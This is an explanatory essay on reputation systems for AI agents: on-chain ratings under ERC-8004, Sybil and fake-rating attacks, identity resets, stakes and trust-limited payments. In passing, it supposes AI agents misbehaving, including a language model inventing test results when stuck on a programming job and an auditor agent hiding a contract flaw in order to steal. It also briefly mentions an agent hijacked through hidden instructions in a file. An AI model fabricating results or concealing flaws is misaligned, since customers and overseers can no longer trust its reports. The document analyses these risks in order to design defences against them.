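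An agent can have a separate reputation for honesty. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a player who announces what it will do and then acts, facing a series of partners who each play only briefly. An honest player always does what it announced, while an opportunist can do something else. The player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty when its partners don't know which actions are open to it, though this may fail when they do know. An auditor's customers often don't know what it can do. For example, a customer can't tell in advance whether Beta can check a certain library, so it helps to know that Beta has been truthful about its limits on other jobs.

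There are also good reasons to be cautious about letting misconduct in one kind of work count against an agent in others. Outsiders often can't tell dishonesty from error. An auditor that fails to report a serious flaw may have hidden it or missed it. If one accusation could ruin an agent in every kind of work, a competitor would only need to get an accusation accepted in the kind where that was easiest. And if an attacker hijacked a single instance with instructions hidden in a file, the incident is evidence of a security weakness, which the operator may since have fixed.

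A language model might invent test results when it gets stuck on a long programming job and never do anything similar when it summarises a document. That kind of falsehood may depend on the task, as skill does, whereas an operator's decision to sell customers' data does not.

A reasonable rule is therefore to treat proven misconduct by the operator as a veto for every kind of task. If it only entered the average, an agent with 499 good jobs and one theft would score 500/502, or more than 0.99. A disputed case, or a fault that clearly belongs to one kind of task, can stay on the card for that kind of task and lead to stricter checks elsewhere.

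### Small jobs and large ones

Good conduct doesn't carry over from one context to another as easily as bad conduct does, especially when the new job offers far more to steal. Suppose that 10% of auditors are opportunists who cheat only when they can take at least $1 million. On jobs with $1,000 at stake they behave exactly like honest auditors. If Beta has done *n* such jobs without cheating, the chance that it is an opportunist is

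$$P(\text{opportunist} \mid n\ \text{clean jobs}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-c)^n}{0.1\,(1-c)^n + 0.9}$$

where *c* is the chance that an opportunist cheats on a small job. Here *c* is zero, so the answer is 10% after one job and still 10% after a thousand. If opportunists cheated on 2% of small jobs at random, a hundred clean jobs would reduce it to about 1.5%.

Kerr and Cohen (2009) complain in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* that researchers often test reputation systems against simple cheaters who act at random, and seldom check whether a motivated attacker could defeat the system. Sabater and Sierra did simulate a trader who behaved well for 66 transactions and then cheated for the next 134. Their score used only the latest 20 ratings, so it fell quickly once the fraud began. That helps when the losses are spread over 134 transactions, but it would be too late for the firm if Beta took $10 million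 the first time it cheated.

Economists have long studied this temptation. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, shows why people build a reputation through reliable service and when they gain by exploiting it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It describes a reputation by its level *F*, which is how good the evaluations are, and its maturity *M*, which is how much evidence supports them. The business customers give the agent, *v*(*F*, *M*), grows with both. An agent with a better record therefore has more future income to lose, but it can also take more in a single fraud. Whether the potential loss or the potential gain grows faster depends on the market, so a long record does not by itself make a large job safe.

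A relying party can allow for this by counting small jobs differently as evidence of honesty. One simple rule gives a clean job with *L_i* at stake the weight

$$w_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L_i}{L}\right)$$

when the new job has *L* at stake. A hundred clean jobs with $1,000 at stake would then count as one hundredth of a job for the $10 million contract. This is harsh, and the right discount is a matter of judgement. The rule shouldn't apply to skill, since a small contract can contain a flaw that is just as hard to find. It shouldn't apply to cheating either, because an agent that steals $1,000 will hardly be more careful with $10 million.

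The firm could also raise the stakes in steps. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) find that stakes increase over time in their model of repeated advice when the possible conflict of interest is large. If the amount doubles after every clean job, only 14 doublings take it from $1,000 to more than $10 million. Starting small exposes an auditor who would cheat for $50,000, but not one who waits until the last step to cheat.

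Reducing what the auditor can take is often more effective. The firm might limit the new contract to $100,000 of customers' money for the first few months. But an auditor that has hidden a flaw can wait until the limit rises, so the firm should have someone else examine the contract before then.

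## Fake reviewers and forged ratings

A public registry can't hold each customer to one rating of Beta, because it can count only accounts, and one person can open as many as they like. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research described how one party can pose as many in a network that has no central authority to check identities. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

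Douceur considered networks that test each newcomer, for instance with a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. If everyone takes the test at the same moment, an attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as up to ρ participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and pass as any number of participants. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails once the attacker controls enough members. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, an attacker can always pose as multiple participants, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

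On ERC-8004, an account only has to pay the network fee to rate an agent. If each account may rate Beta once, Beta's operator needs thirty accounts for thirty ratings. At the median price of $0.0027 per rating on Base, the ratings would cost about eight cents in total, plus small fees to fund the accounts. The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can use a new account.

### How many agents are there?

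Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few that a customer could use:

| | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share owned by the top 1% of accounts | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
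| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The shares in the second row come to roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Even this probably overstates the number of working agents. The abstract refers to live services, but an agent qualifies if its file lists a service, even if the service doesn't respond.

Many descriptions were copies. Only 98,702 agents had a usable description, and there were 14,530 distinct texts among them. A single sentence about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" described 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Chain. Operators who left the file location empty when registering rarely added one later. Of the few Ethereum agents that did get one later, 92% got it within a day.

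Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey that now includes data to September 2026, count 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. This is three times the figure of Xiong and colleagues, but the two counts don't conflict, because the survey covers more chains and a later date. The count doesn't show how many of the agents work. Shen and colleagues also found 432,913 payments on Base through the payment protocol x402, which is less than one per registered agent. But Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, cite more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, so the two payment figures must differ greatly in definition or coverage.

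### What the ratings measure

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a score that others can trust. The ratings behind it must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile ratings must not be enough to shift the score arbitrarily. Each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it brings in. They conclude that the registry as deployed meets none of these conditions.

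The ratings fail the first condition because the contract accepts almost any number under any tag. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these were revenues. All 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, and all 2,946 tagged "trade" were 0. If one customer gives Beta 90 for quality and another gives it a 1 to confirm that it can be reached, the second rating is favourable but lowers Beta's average over all tags from 90 to 45.5.

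If scores measured quality, an agent that works on two chains should get similar scores on both. Xiong and colleagues found no link between the two scores for 159 agents rated on both BNB Chain and Base (a correlation of 0.05) or for 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base (0.14). Nearly all 159 agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Chain, which leaves little variation to compare and weakens the first result as evidence.

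Hardly any ratings come with evidence of a transaction. Among ratings with a readable report, 95.4% on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and all on BNB Chain mentioned neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 41% of the rated agents had no description file at the end of the study, so it is unclear how an ordinary customer would have learned what they offered.

A reviewer may have left the evidence out. To allow for this, Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The paper says the others had never paid in USDC, the dollar-linked token that x402 normally uses, but the check can't establish that because it misses ordinary USDC transfers. It also misses payments from a second account and the use of free services. It does show that at least 94.9% of the ratings came from accounts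 that had made no x402 payments.

### Moving a score with one rating

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants the mean to be τ. One more rating with the value *v* makes the mean (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives the value the attacker needs:

$$v = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

If Beta has 30 ratings with a mean of 85, a competitor can lower the mean to 50 with a single rating of −1,000 (31 × 50 − 30 × 85). Beta's operator can instead raise it from 85 to 95 with one rating of 395. A long record gives almost no protection, because the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero.

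The obvious repair is to accept only values from 0 to some maximum *U*, such as 100. The attacker then needs *k* ratings at the maximum, which make the mean (*nm* + *kU*)/(*n* + *k*). This reaches τ when

$$k \ge \frac{n\,(\tau - m)}{U - \tau}$$

To pull a score down with ratings of zero, the attacker needs at least *n*(*m* − τ)/τ.

The cap helps agents with long records, which few agents have. Xiong and colleagues took 90 as the score at which a customer might trust an agent. On each chain, a single rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent to that score. For example, an agent with two ratings averaging 85 would reach 90 with one more rating of 100. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall below 90 after 171 ratings of zero, which would cost $0.46 at the Base price.

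They compare the cost on Base with what agents had earned. Among agents to which they could clearly assign at least one payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. But an attacker can't necessarily gain what the agent has already earned, and few people would mount an attack for $0.70. The low cost matters more for jobs like the firm's audit, where a few false ratings could win a $20,000 fee.

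### Would a median be better?

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme ratings. The median is the middle rating when all are sorted, so one rating of −1,000 moves it no further than one rating of 0. An attacker therefore needs many ratings rather than one extreme one.

The next table shows how many false ratings it would take to move Beta's score if all 30 genuine ratings were between 80 and 90.

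| Scoring rule | To bring 85 down to 50 | To raise 85 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without limits | 1 | 1 |
| Mean with values from 0 to 100 | 21 | 60 |
| Median | 30 | 30 or 31 |

The median protects Beta better than the capped mean does against a hostile competitor, but it is easier to inflate. An attacker only has to match the number of genuine ratings to raise the median, but has to outweigh them to bring the capped mean close to 100, which takes more ratings the closer the target is to the cap. At the Base price, though, all of these attacks cost less than 20 cents.

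A median also hides rare failures. If a good audit gets 100 and a bad one 0, an auditor that failed 4 times in 30 has a median of 100, and so does one that failed 14 times. To tell them apart, the firm could cap the values and keep the mean, or ask for the share of failures. In either case, it could limit how much one reviewer counts. None of these methods works if most of the ratings are false.

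### Following the money to the reviewers

To estimate how many reviewers were Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues looked at where each account's money came from. A new account needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first amount. Their method has three steps:

1. For each reviewer, find the account that first sent it money.
2. Follow these links back through other reviewers to a common source. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same group.
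3. Merge groups that have the same source on different chains.

By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to a group. Without the ratings from these reviewers, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings. A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures for the same calculation, 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.

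The test has a serious weakness because it can flag honest reviewers who use the same exchange. People often buy cryptocurrency on an exchange and withdraw it to a new account. The exchange usually pays out from a few accounts, so thousands of strangers can have the same first funder. If 100 honest customers withdrew money from five such accounts and then rated Beta, the test would put all of them into five suspicious groups. The groups would be larger if the exchange used one address on several chains.

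Xiong and colleagues leave out funders that are smart contracts, but an exchange's payout account is normally an ordinary account with a private key. They mention no exception for exchanges, so their method doesn't rule out this error. A company that sets up accounts for its staff or customers could also appear as a group.

The Ethereum results need the most caution. The flagged accounts wrote about 2.8 ratings each and the others about 11, although accounts made for mass rating would be expected to write more. The test also flagged all 40 Ethereum ratings that came with evidence of a payment or a task. Among agents with a valid file and a service, 81% had flagged ratings, and where other ratings remained, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers promote the agents most likely to find customers, but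 satisfied customers who got their money from an exchange would also give working agents high ratings.

The results on Base are harder to interpret. The test flagged 92.6% of ratings with a payment proof and the same share of those without one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a reviewer's own claim of payment is worthless. But they also traced 669 of these proofs to real transfers, 668 of them into the same escrow contract, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. Some of these reviewers may have been honest buyers, while others may have paid themselves or copied someone else's proof. The data don't distinguish between these cases.

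The study's behavioural evidence is much stronger. On BNB Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they wrote 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. An exchange's customers wouldn't produce this pattern by chance. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder gave 90 ratings to only three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

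One way to describe such groups is the share of their ratings that repeat an earlier pairing of reviewer and agent:

$$\text{repeated share} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different reviewer–agent pairs}}{\text{number of ratings}}$$

It was 87% for the group on BNB Chain and 70% for the one on Ethereum. A low value can be suspicious too. On Base, one operator had funded 80 accounts, and each gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one then became inactive. The operator had sent the money through a smart contract, so the main test, which excludes such funders, would have missed this group.

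These errors are hard to fix together. If the test ignored exchanges, attackers could fund each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal from one. Applying the test to random accounts that never rated an agent would at least show how often ordinary users share a funder. A better rule would probably require both a common funder and unusual behaviour.

A common funder also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Many ratings on Base have tags such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which suggests automated risk checks. A company that runs such checks from twenty accounts may be honest, but a customer should still count its view only once. The flagged ratings often lowered scores. In the paper's main table, agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed had median scores about 10 points higher on BNB Chain and 9 points higher on Base. However, the appendix gives a difference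 of only 0.2 points for Base, so the Base result is weak evidence.

### Raw signals and finished scores

ERC-8004 never promised a reliable score. Its later 2025 draft on Ethereum's proposals site concedes that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. The draft says the standard makes the signals public in a common format, and it expects many others to build reputation systems on top. CryptoSlate reports that the newer text takes the same position and leaves marketplaces, insurers and auditors to compute their own scores. According to a blog post by the vendor RNWY, Davide Crapis, who co-wrote the standard, has also spoken of independent "watchtowers" that would monitor agents.

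This division of labour is reasonable in some respects. An insurer and a buyer of cheap translations need different scores, and a fixed formula in the contract would be hard to correct. Some services have started to filter the ratings. Quicknode's directory counts only values from 0 to 100 under approved tags. This filter would exclude the rating of −1,000, but all 800 perfect scores from the 80 accounts on Base could pass if they had an approved tag.

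The reply is weaker when the raw signals lack information that nobody can add later. If a rating doesn't identify a payment or a job, a scoring service can't tell which job it was about. Reviewers would also need to use a common scale for each tag when they enter their ratings. Xiong and colleagues therefore want the standard itself to define units and ranges, and to record whether each rating has evidence behind it. They sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response to its comments.

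### What stronger checks cost newcomers

Each defence against Sybil identities makes ratings harder to produce, which is a bigger problem for a new agent with three customers than for an established one.

**Ratings tied to payments.** Requiring reviewers to have paid the agent's registered wallet would exclude people who never bought from the agent, but Beta's operator can buy from Beta. It can send $20,000 from a second account to Beta's wallet, which it also controls, and do this thirty times with the same money. The chain would then show $600,000 in payments for thirty false audits, but the operator would have paid only network fees. A 1% marketplace fee would add $6,000 to the cost, which is a better deterrent, but the fee would also apply to every honest sale.

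The rule would exclude honest customers who paid by bank transfer or received a free trial, and free trials are one of the few ways a newcomer can attract its first customers. It would also exclude many who paid through escrow. In Xiong and colleagues' data, the escrow paid sellers at addresses that never matched the wallets in the agents' registrations.

**Limits per reviewer and per funder.** One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each reviewer once would have reduced those ratings to one. This does little harm to honest agents, although a regular customer's long experience then counts no more than a single purchase. A limit per funder is harsher. If Beta's first ten customers all withdrew their money from the same exchange account, they would count as one. An attacker who knows the rule can fund its accounts from several exchanges.

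**Proof of personhood.** Such a system tries to give each human being exactly one credential, for example after a check of official documents or an eye scan. To protect privacy, the person can keep a secret number *s* and, for each agent *a* they rate, publish only

$$N = H(s, a)$$

with a zero-knowledge proof that *s* belongs to someone on the list of enrolled people. A second rating of the same agent gives the same *N*, so the contract can reject it. Ratings of different agents give different values, so others can't link them to one person.

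This is the most direct answer to Douceur's problem, but it brings back an authority that decides who is a person. People who lack documents or refuse a scan can't submit ratings, and a newcomer whose customers are mostly companies or other agents may have few people who can rate it. The credential also doesn't show that its holder bought anything. Beta's operator could pay thirty real people to write good reviews, or rent their credentials.

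**Staked ratings.** A reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it if someone proves the rating false. Suppose an attacker needs 30 false ratings to win a $20,000 fee, and each has a 10% chance of exposure. The deposit must then be at least

$$\frac{20{,}000}{30 \times 0.1} \approx \$6{,}667$$

per rating to make the attack unprofitable on average. Few customers would risk that to review a $20 job, since they gain nothing from the review. Critics of a large company would have most to fear, because it could dispute every bad rating. A new agent would have trouble finding anyone to write its first review.

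### AgentValve

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest buyers can lose to all of an attacker's identities combined, rather than trying to identify false reviewers.

Each agent gives certain others a limited amount of trust, measured in money. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent trusts agent X up to $500, and X trusts Beta up to $300. A payment from the firm to Beta then works as follows:

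1. A program outside the blockchain looks for one or more paths of trust that can carry the whole payment. Here the path through X can carry $300.
2. A smart contract checks the paths, pays Beta and reserves the amount on every link, so that no other payment can use it at the same time.
3. After the job, the firm gives feedback. If it is good, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the firm to Beta worth the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the reservation. Bad feedback destroys the reserved trust permanently.

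Let *H* be the honest agents and *A* all the identities an attacker controls. Every path from *H* to *A* has to cross a link from an honest agent to one of the attacker's. The honest agents' possible loss *F* at time *t* therefore can't exceed the total trust *c* on those links:

$$F_H(t) \le \sum_{i \in H,\ j \in A} c_t(i, j)$$

If honest agents have two such links worth $10 each, they can lose at most $20. That limit holds even if the attacker creates 10,000 identities that trust one another with millions of dollars.

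An attacker could also pose as a buyer and use bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. To do so, it needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying an honest seller. If a path can have at most *h* links, the attacker can destroy at most *h* − 1 dollars of this trust for each dollar it pays honest sellers. With a maximum of four links, an attacker that pays $100 could destroy up to $300 of trust.

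Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network they built from 2026 Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 synthetic Sybil identities. Losses stayed within the limit. Because the design guarantees this limit, the result mostly confirms that the prototype implements the design correctly. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum prices. This is negligible for an audit but not for the typical paid agent on Base, which had received $0.70 in total.

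A new seller has no links, but it can buy one from a trust root, an agent that the system's designers assume to be honest. It pays a nonrefundable fee and receives trust worth the same amount, so an attacker gains nothing by paying $100 to steal $100. But an honest newcomer also has to pay $20,000 before it can sell a $20,000 audit, unless it starts with small jobs. Whoever chooses the trust roots has much the same power as whoever chooses the starting list in EigenTrust.

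Trust can grow quickly once a seller has some. If a buyer trusts a seller up to a limit of $100 and always buys jobs of the full amount, each good rating doubles the limit, which reaches $25,600 after eight jobs. As with other stakes that rise in steps, an attacker can wait and cheat on the ninth job. The buyer could then lose $25,600 without exceeding the limit, because the limit grew with the attacker's record.

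Feedback also has a deadline, after which the contract releases the reserved trust as if the feedback had been neutral. If the firm discovers a missed flaw months after the audit, it can no longer destroy the trust that supported the payment, and Beta can use that trust to win another job. The limit also covers only the payment. The firm could lose its $20,000 fee to a dishonest auditor, but a thief who knew about the flaw could take the $10 million in the audited contract.

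## Abandoning a bad reputation and starting again

Suppose Beta hides a flaw, customers find out, and its score collapses. Its operator can register a new agent the same afternoon for a network fee, run the same program on the same machine, and bid for the next audit with an empty record. This is an identity reset, also called whitewashing. A purchasing agent can't tell whether a bidder without a record is new or has just abandoned a bad reputation.

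### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how much cooperation can survive when people can freely take new names. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see each name's past actions.

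If nobody can change names, a mild rule under which players cheat only those who broke the rule in the last round keeps them honest. A player who breaks it gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, provided the player is still in the game. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer, whom the rule protects.

Veterans therefore have to treat newcomers worse than they treat each other. In the equilibrium that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans cheat them with probability *q*. This deters cheating if the expected cost of restarting is at least the 1 that a cheater gains. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the condition is

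$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,q \ge 1$$

The first factor is the chance of still being in the game next round. The second is the payoff a player loses by having a new name in a round with dues. The player loses 2 on meeting a veteran and 1 on meeting another newcomer, because a veteran could have cheated that newcomer. If 10% of players leave each round (α = 0.1), *q* has to be about 58%. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 a round instead of 1.

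They also prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. For example, if veterans distrusted newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, they would still distrust them almost all the time, because in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round.

The loss is 5% in a game where cheating gains only as much as one ordinary round brings in. An auditor that earns $20,000 a job and could steal $10 million would gain as much from the theft as from 500 jobs, so its dues would have to be far higher. The loss also grows when names come and go faster, reaching 11% at a turnover of 20% a round.

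*Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) describes the same conflict in communities that rate their members. A higher starting rating for new members makes the community better off, but it also lets a badly rated member gain more by leaving and rejoining. The beta reputation has this problem too. A new agent scores 1/2, so an agent with two successes and four failures, which scores 3/8, improves its score by starting again.

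### When cheating pays

An operator with a good reputation gives up something valuable when it restarts. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the level and maturity of an agent's reputation determine how much money *v* customers entrust to it in each period. An honest agent earns a fee on this money and chooses how much effort to put into its work. More effort costs more now but brings better ratings, and so more business, later. The agent can instead cheat once, keep a share θ of the money, and restart with a reputation that has a low level and hardly any maturity.

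Cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds the sum of the lost future income, the cost of re-entry and any forfeited stake:

$$\theta v - \pi > \beta\,(V_{stay} - V_{new}) + K + S$$

Here π is the profit from working honestly in this period. *V_stay* is the value of all later income with the old record, and *V_new* is its value after a restart. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of income that arrives one period later. *K* is the cost of re-entry, and *S* is the stake.

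An illustrative example shows how much depends on the time it takes to rebuild. Suppose an agent earns 10 a period, β is 0.95, and the agent earns only half as much for *n* periods after a restart. At the start of rebuilding, the loss is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} 5 \times 0.95^{t} = 100\,(1 - 0.95^{n})$$

Rebuilding for 20 periods therefore costs about 64, and rebuilding for 2 periods costs about 10. If cheating brings in 30 more than honest work, the threat of losing the record is enough to deter cheating in the slow case but far too weak in the fast one. The agent's old record is worth the same in both cases, but customers trust the new name sooner in the fast one.

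Gatta and colleagues also consider a cheater that keeps its name and takes a bad rating. If its damaged record is still better than an empty one, it has more incentive to cheat than if it had to restart, other things being equal. Their numerical solution generally agrees. Since one fraud hardly lowers the average of a long record, a marketplace that only records the fraud may punish it less than one that closes the account. However, they model the two outcomes separately, while a real operator may be able to choose whether to keep the old name or drop it, and would pick whichever left it better off.

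### Why a better reputation can raise the temptation

Gatta and colleagues also work out when the extra money that a well-regarded agent could take outweighs the extra fees it could lose. They do this for reputations that change very slowly, so that a restarted agent earns little for a long time. If there is no stake and *f* is the fee per dollar entrusted, the temptation grows with reputation when

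$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on one dollar in every period from now on. In the paper's main set of numbers, a cheater can take 70% of the money and an honest agent earns 6%. With β = 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20 per dollar, more than the 0.70 from cheating, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. With β = 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.60, so a better reputation makes it less reliable.

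At β = 0.9, only the cost of re-entry keeps smaller agents honest. This cost is fixed at 0.05, where 1 is the largest possible volume of business. According to the formula for slow change, cheating becomes profitable once an agent's volume exceeds about 0.45. An agent can exceed that volume through years of good work, so a customer who simply picks the top-ranked agent may pick one with a strong reason to cheat.

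A stake can change this. If tying up money costs 3% a period, the same formula implies that a stake of about 8% of the volume makes cheating unprofitable for every agent. Deterring an agent that ignored the future entirely would take a stake of about 61%, so reputation still provides much of the deterrence even with a stake.

Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model on a grid of 300 levels by 300 maturities. Larger stakes and more patient agents generally reduced the range of reputations at which agents gained by cheating. The simple formula matched the full solution almost exactly when a reputation moved 0.1% of the way from its old value towards the new evidence each period. The match worsened as they raised this rate towards 20%, and in places the temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation.

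The parameters were assumed, not estimated from real markets, so the results show that a good reputation can be dangerous but not how often it is. The formula also fits ERC-8004 poorly at present, because when an agent has only two ratings, the next one makes up a third of its average.

### Entry fees and probation

An entry fee raises *K*. In the illustrative example with two periods of rebuilding, a fee of 25 brings the cost of restarting to about 35, enough to deter an agent that would gain 30. Newcomers who have paid can then be treated like everyone else. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee need not waste anything if existing players share the proceeds, since an average player eventually gets the money back. But players who stay only briefly don't recover the fee, and the payments may keep others in the game after they have lost interest.

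Fees that go to somebody else shut out people with little money. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which an honest player earns about 10 in total, and money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. To stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee must be more than 100, which no poor player would pay.

Differences in size between agents cause a similar problem. Suppose another agent in the illustrative example has ten times as much business. It would gain 300 by cheating and lose about 98 while rebuilding, so the fee would have to be above 200 to deter it. The smaller agent's entire future income is worth only 200, so it would never enter the market. The fee could depend on the size of the jobs an agent wants to take, but then a newcomer would pay the most when it tries to win its first large contract.

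Probation restricts newcomers to small tasks until they have a record. It requires no upfront payment, but customers lose the help of capable newcomers on larger jobs, and the newcomers lose income. It shuts out operators who can't afford months of poorly paid work, as well as agents whose work doesn't come in small pieces. An operator can also put several names through probation at the same time and keep the spares, so that it can later abandon a bad name and restart without another probation.

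Friedman and Resnick show that slow starts of this kind are more wasteful than dues that benefit veterans, because nobody gains from a job that doesn't happen. In their examples of such dues from early online trade, new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and a trader without a reputation had to send a card first when swapping Magic game cards with a stranger. A new auditor could offer the firm a low price for a full audit. But a discount doesn't limit how much a dishonest auditor can steal, and Zhang and colleagues note that a reputation score by itself doesn't either.

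A hardware report that links a newcomer's program to earlier tests can help the newcomer show its skill from the first day, but it gives little evidence of whether the operator is honest.

### Stakes and the question of who decides

A stake is a deposit that an agent forfeits after proven misconduct, a penalty called slashing. Unlike a fee, the stake goes back to an agent that behaves well, and its size can depend on the value of each job. A new agent can offer a stake even if it has no track record.

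A stake ties up money that the auditor could use elsewhere. Suppose a firm offers an auditor $20,000 for a job but demands a stake of $1 million for six months, because missed flaws often come to light late. If the auditor could have earned 8% a year on the money, the stake costs it $40,000, twice its fee. An honest auditor would turn the job down, while one that planned to steal $10 million could easily accept the cost. Stakes this large also shut out operators without much capital, however skilled they are.

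Gatta and colleagues assume that holding a stake always costs less than the fee. They leave stakes above that limit, which they call over-staking, to future work. Even below the limit, a larger stake never leads honest agents to put in more effort and may lead them to put in less, because it reduces their profit from extra business. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also reduce its cost to honest agents.

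Slashing requires someone to decide that misconduct occurred. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to bonds because a fee needs no central authority to judge behaviour. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, holds the customer's payment in escrow until an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer. A marketplace could let the same evaluator decide whether to slash the agent's stake, but the customer and the agent would first have to agree on an evaluator.

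A smart contract can decide simple cases, such as when an agent misses a deadline or signs two contradictory statements. It can't determine whether an auditor hid a flaw or overlooked it. The model leaves out this problem by assuming that a cheater always loses its stake. If an evaluator instead convicts a quarter of dishonest auditors and 1% of honest ones, a $1 million stake deters a fraud only if the gain is below $250,000. It also costs an honest auditor $10,000 a job on average, half its fee. A large company can absorb such losses, but a single mistaken verdict could bankrupt a small operator.

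### One name per person or company

A marketplace can also check which person or company is behind each agent, and ban that party after a fraud. This comes close to the fixed names in Friedman and Resnick's model, where players cooperate almost all the time and newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment at first. However, the marketplace has to check documents, and operators give up their privacy. The check also excludes developers who publish under a pseudonym and people without accepted identity documents. The people behind a banned company can found a new one, so the marketplace also has to record who controls each company.

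Friedman and Resnick propose a more private version, in which everyone can get a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each market. It works with a blind signature, which lets somebody sign a message without seeing it:

1. Beta's operator creates a new pair of keys and disguises the public key by combining it with a random number.
2. The operator signs the disguised key with a key tied to its legal identity, and sends it to an intermediary.
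3. The intermediary checks that this person has not yet received an identifier for this market. It then signs the disguised key and returns it.
4. The operator removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

In a common version of this method, the intermediary has a public number *e* and a secret number *d* that reverses its effect. The operator sends the public key *x* multiplied by *r^e*, where *r* is the random number. The intermediary returns

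$$(x\,r^{e})^{d} = x^{d}\,r$$

where all calculations are modulo a large number. Dividing by *r* gives *x^d*, the signature on *x*. Customers can verify that Beta's name is the only one of its kind that its operator can have in this market, but even the intermediary doesn't know which operator has which name. Operators can still use ordinary names, though customers will distrust them.

An operator can get around the limit by borrowing other people's legal identities. How widely the market is defined may also matter. A cheater can move to another market if each type of audit counts as a separate one, but treating the whole internet as one market lets anyone link everything an operator does under its name. The scheme was also designed for people who act under one name, so an operator with twenty agents would have to put them all under the same identifier or obtain a different kind of certificate.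 Because nobody can find out who the operator is, a victim can avoid Beta in future but can't sue.

False accusations do more damage when restarting is impossible. The rule in Friedman and Resnick's model punishes a player for only one round, so a mistake is not ruinous. A marketplace with permanent names similarly needs appeals, or a date after which an old offence no longer counts.

### Buying a good record

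An operator that has lost its reputation doesn't have to rebuild it if it can buy an identity with a good one, and an ERC-8004 token keeps its ratings when it is sold. In the illustrative example, rebuilding for 20 periods costs 64. If someone sells an equally good record for 15, cheating costs only 15 plus any fee or stake. The price of identities with good records therefore limits how much reputation can deter cheating.

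Allowing operators to sell their names can encourage good behaviour. Friedman and Resnick mention work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who showed that an owner who can sell a name when leaving the market has a reason to protect its reputation until then. An operator who is about to retire and can't sell has no future income to lose. But this works only if misconduct becomes known before the sale is complete.

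How much of an agent's reputation a buyer should inherit depends on what comes with the name. A proposed Ethereum token standard would transfer an agent's encrypted model, memory and character to the buyer along with the token. If the program and its hash stay the same, the old audits are still good evidence of skill. They are much weaker evidence of honesty, because the new operator was not involved in them.

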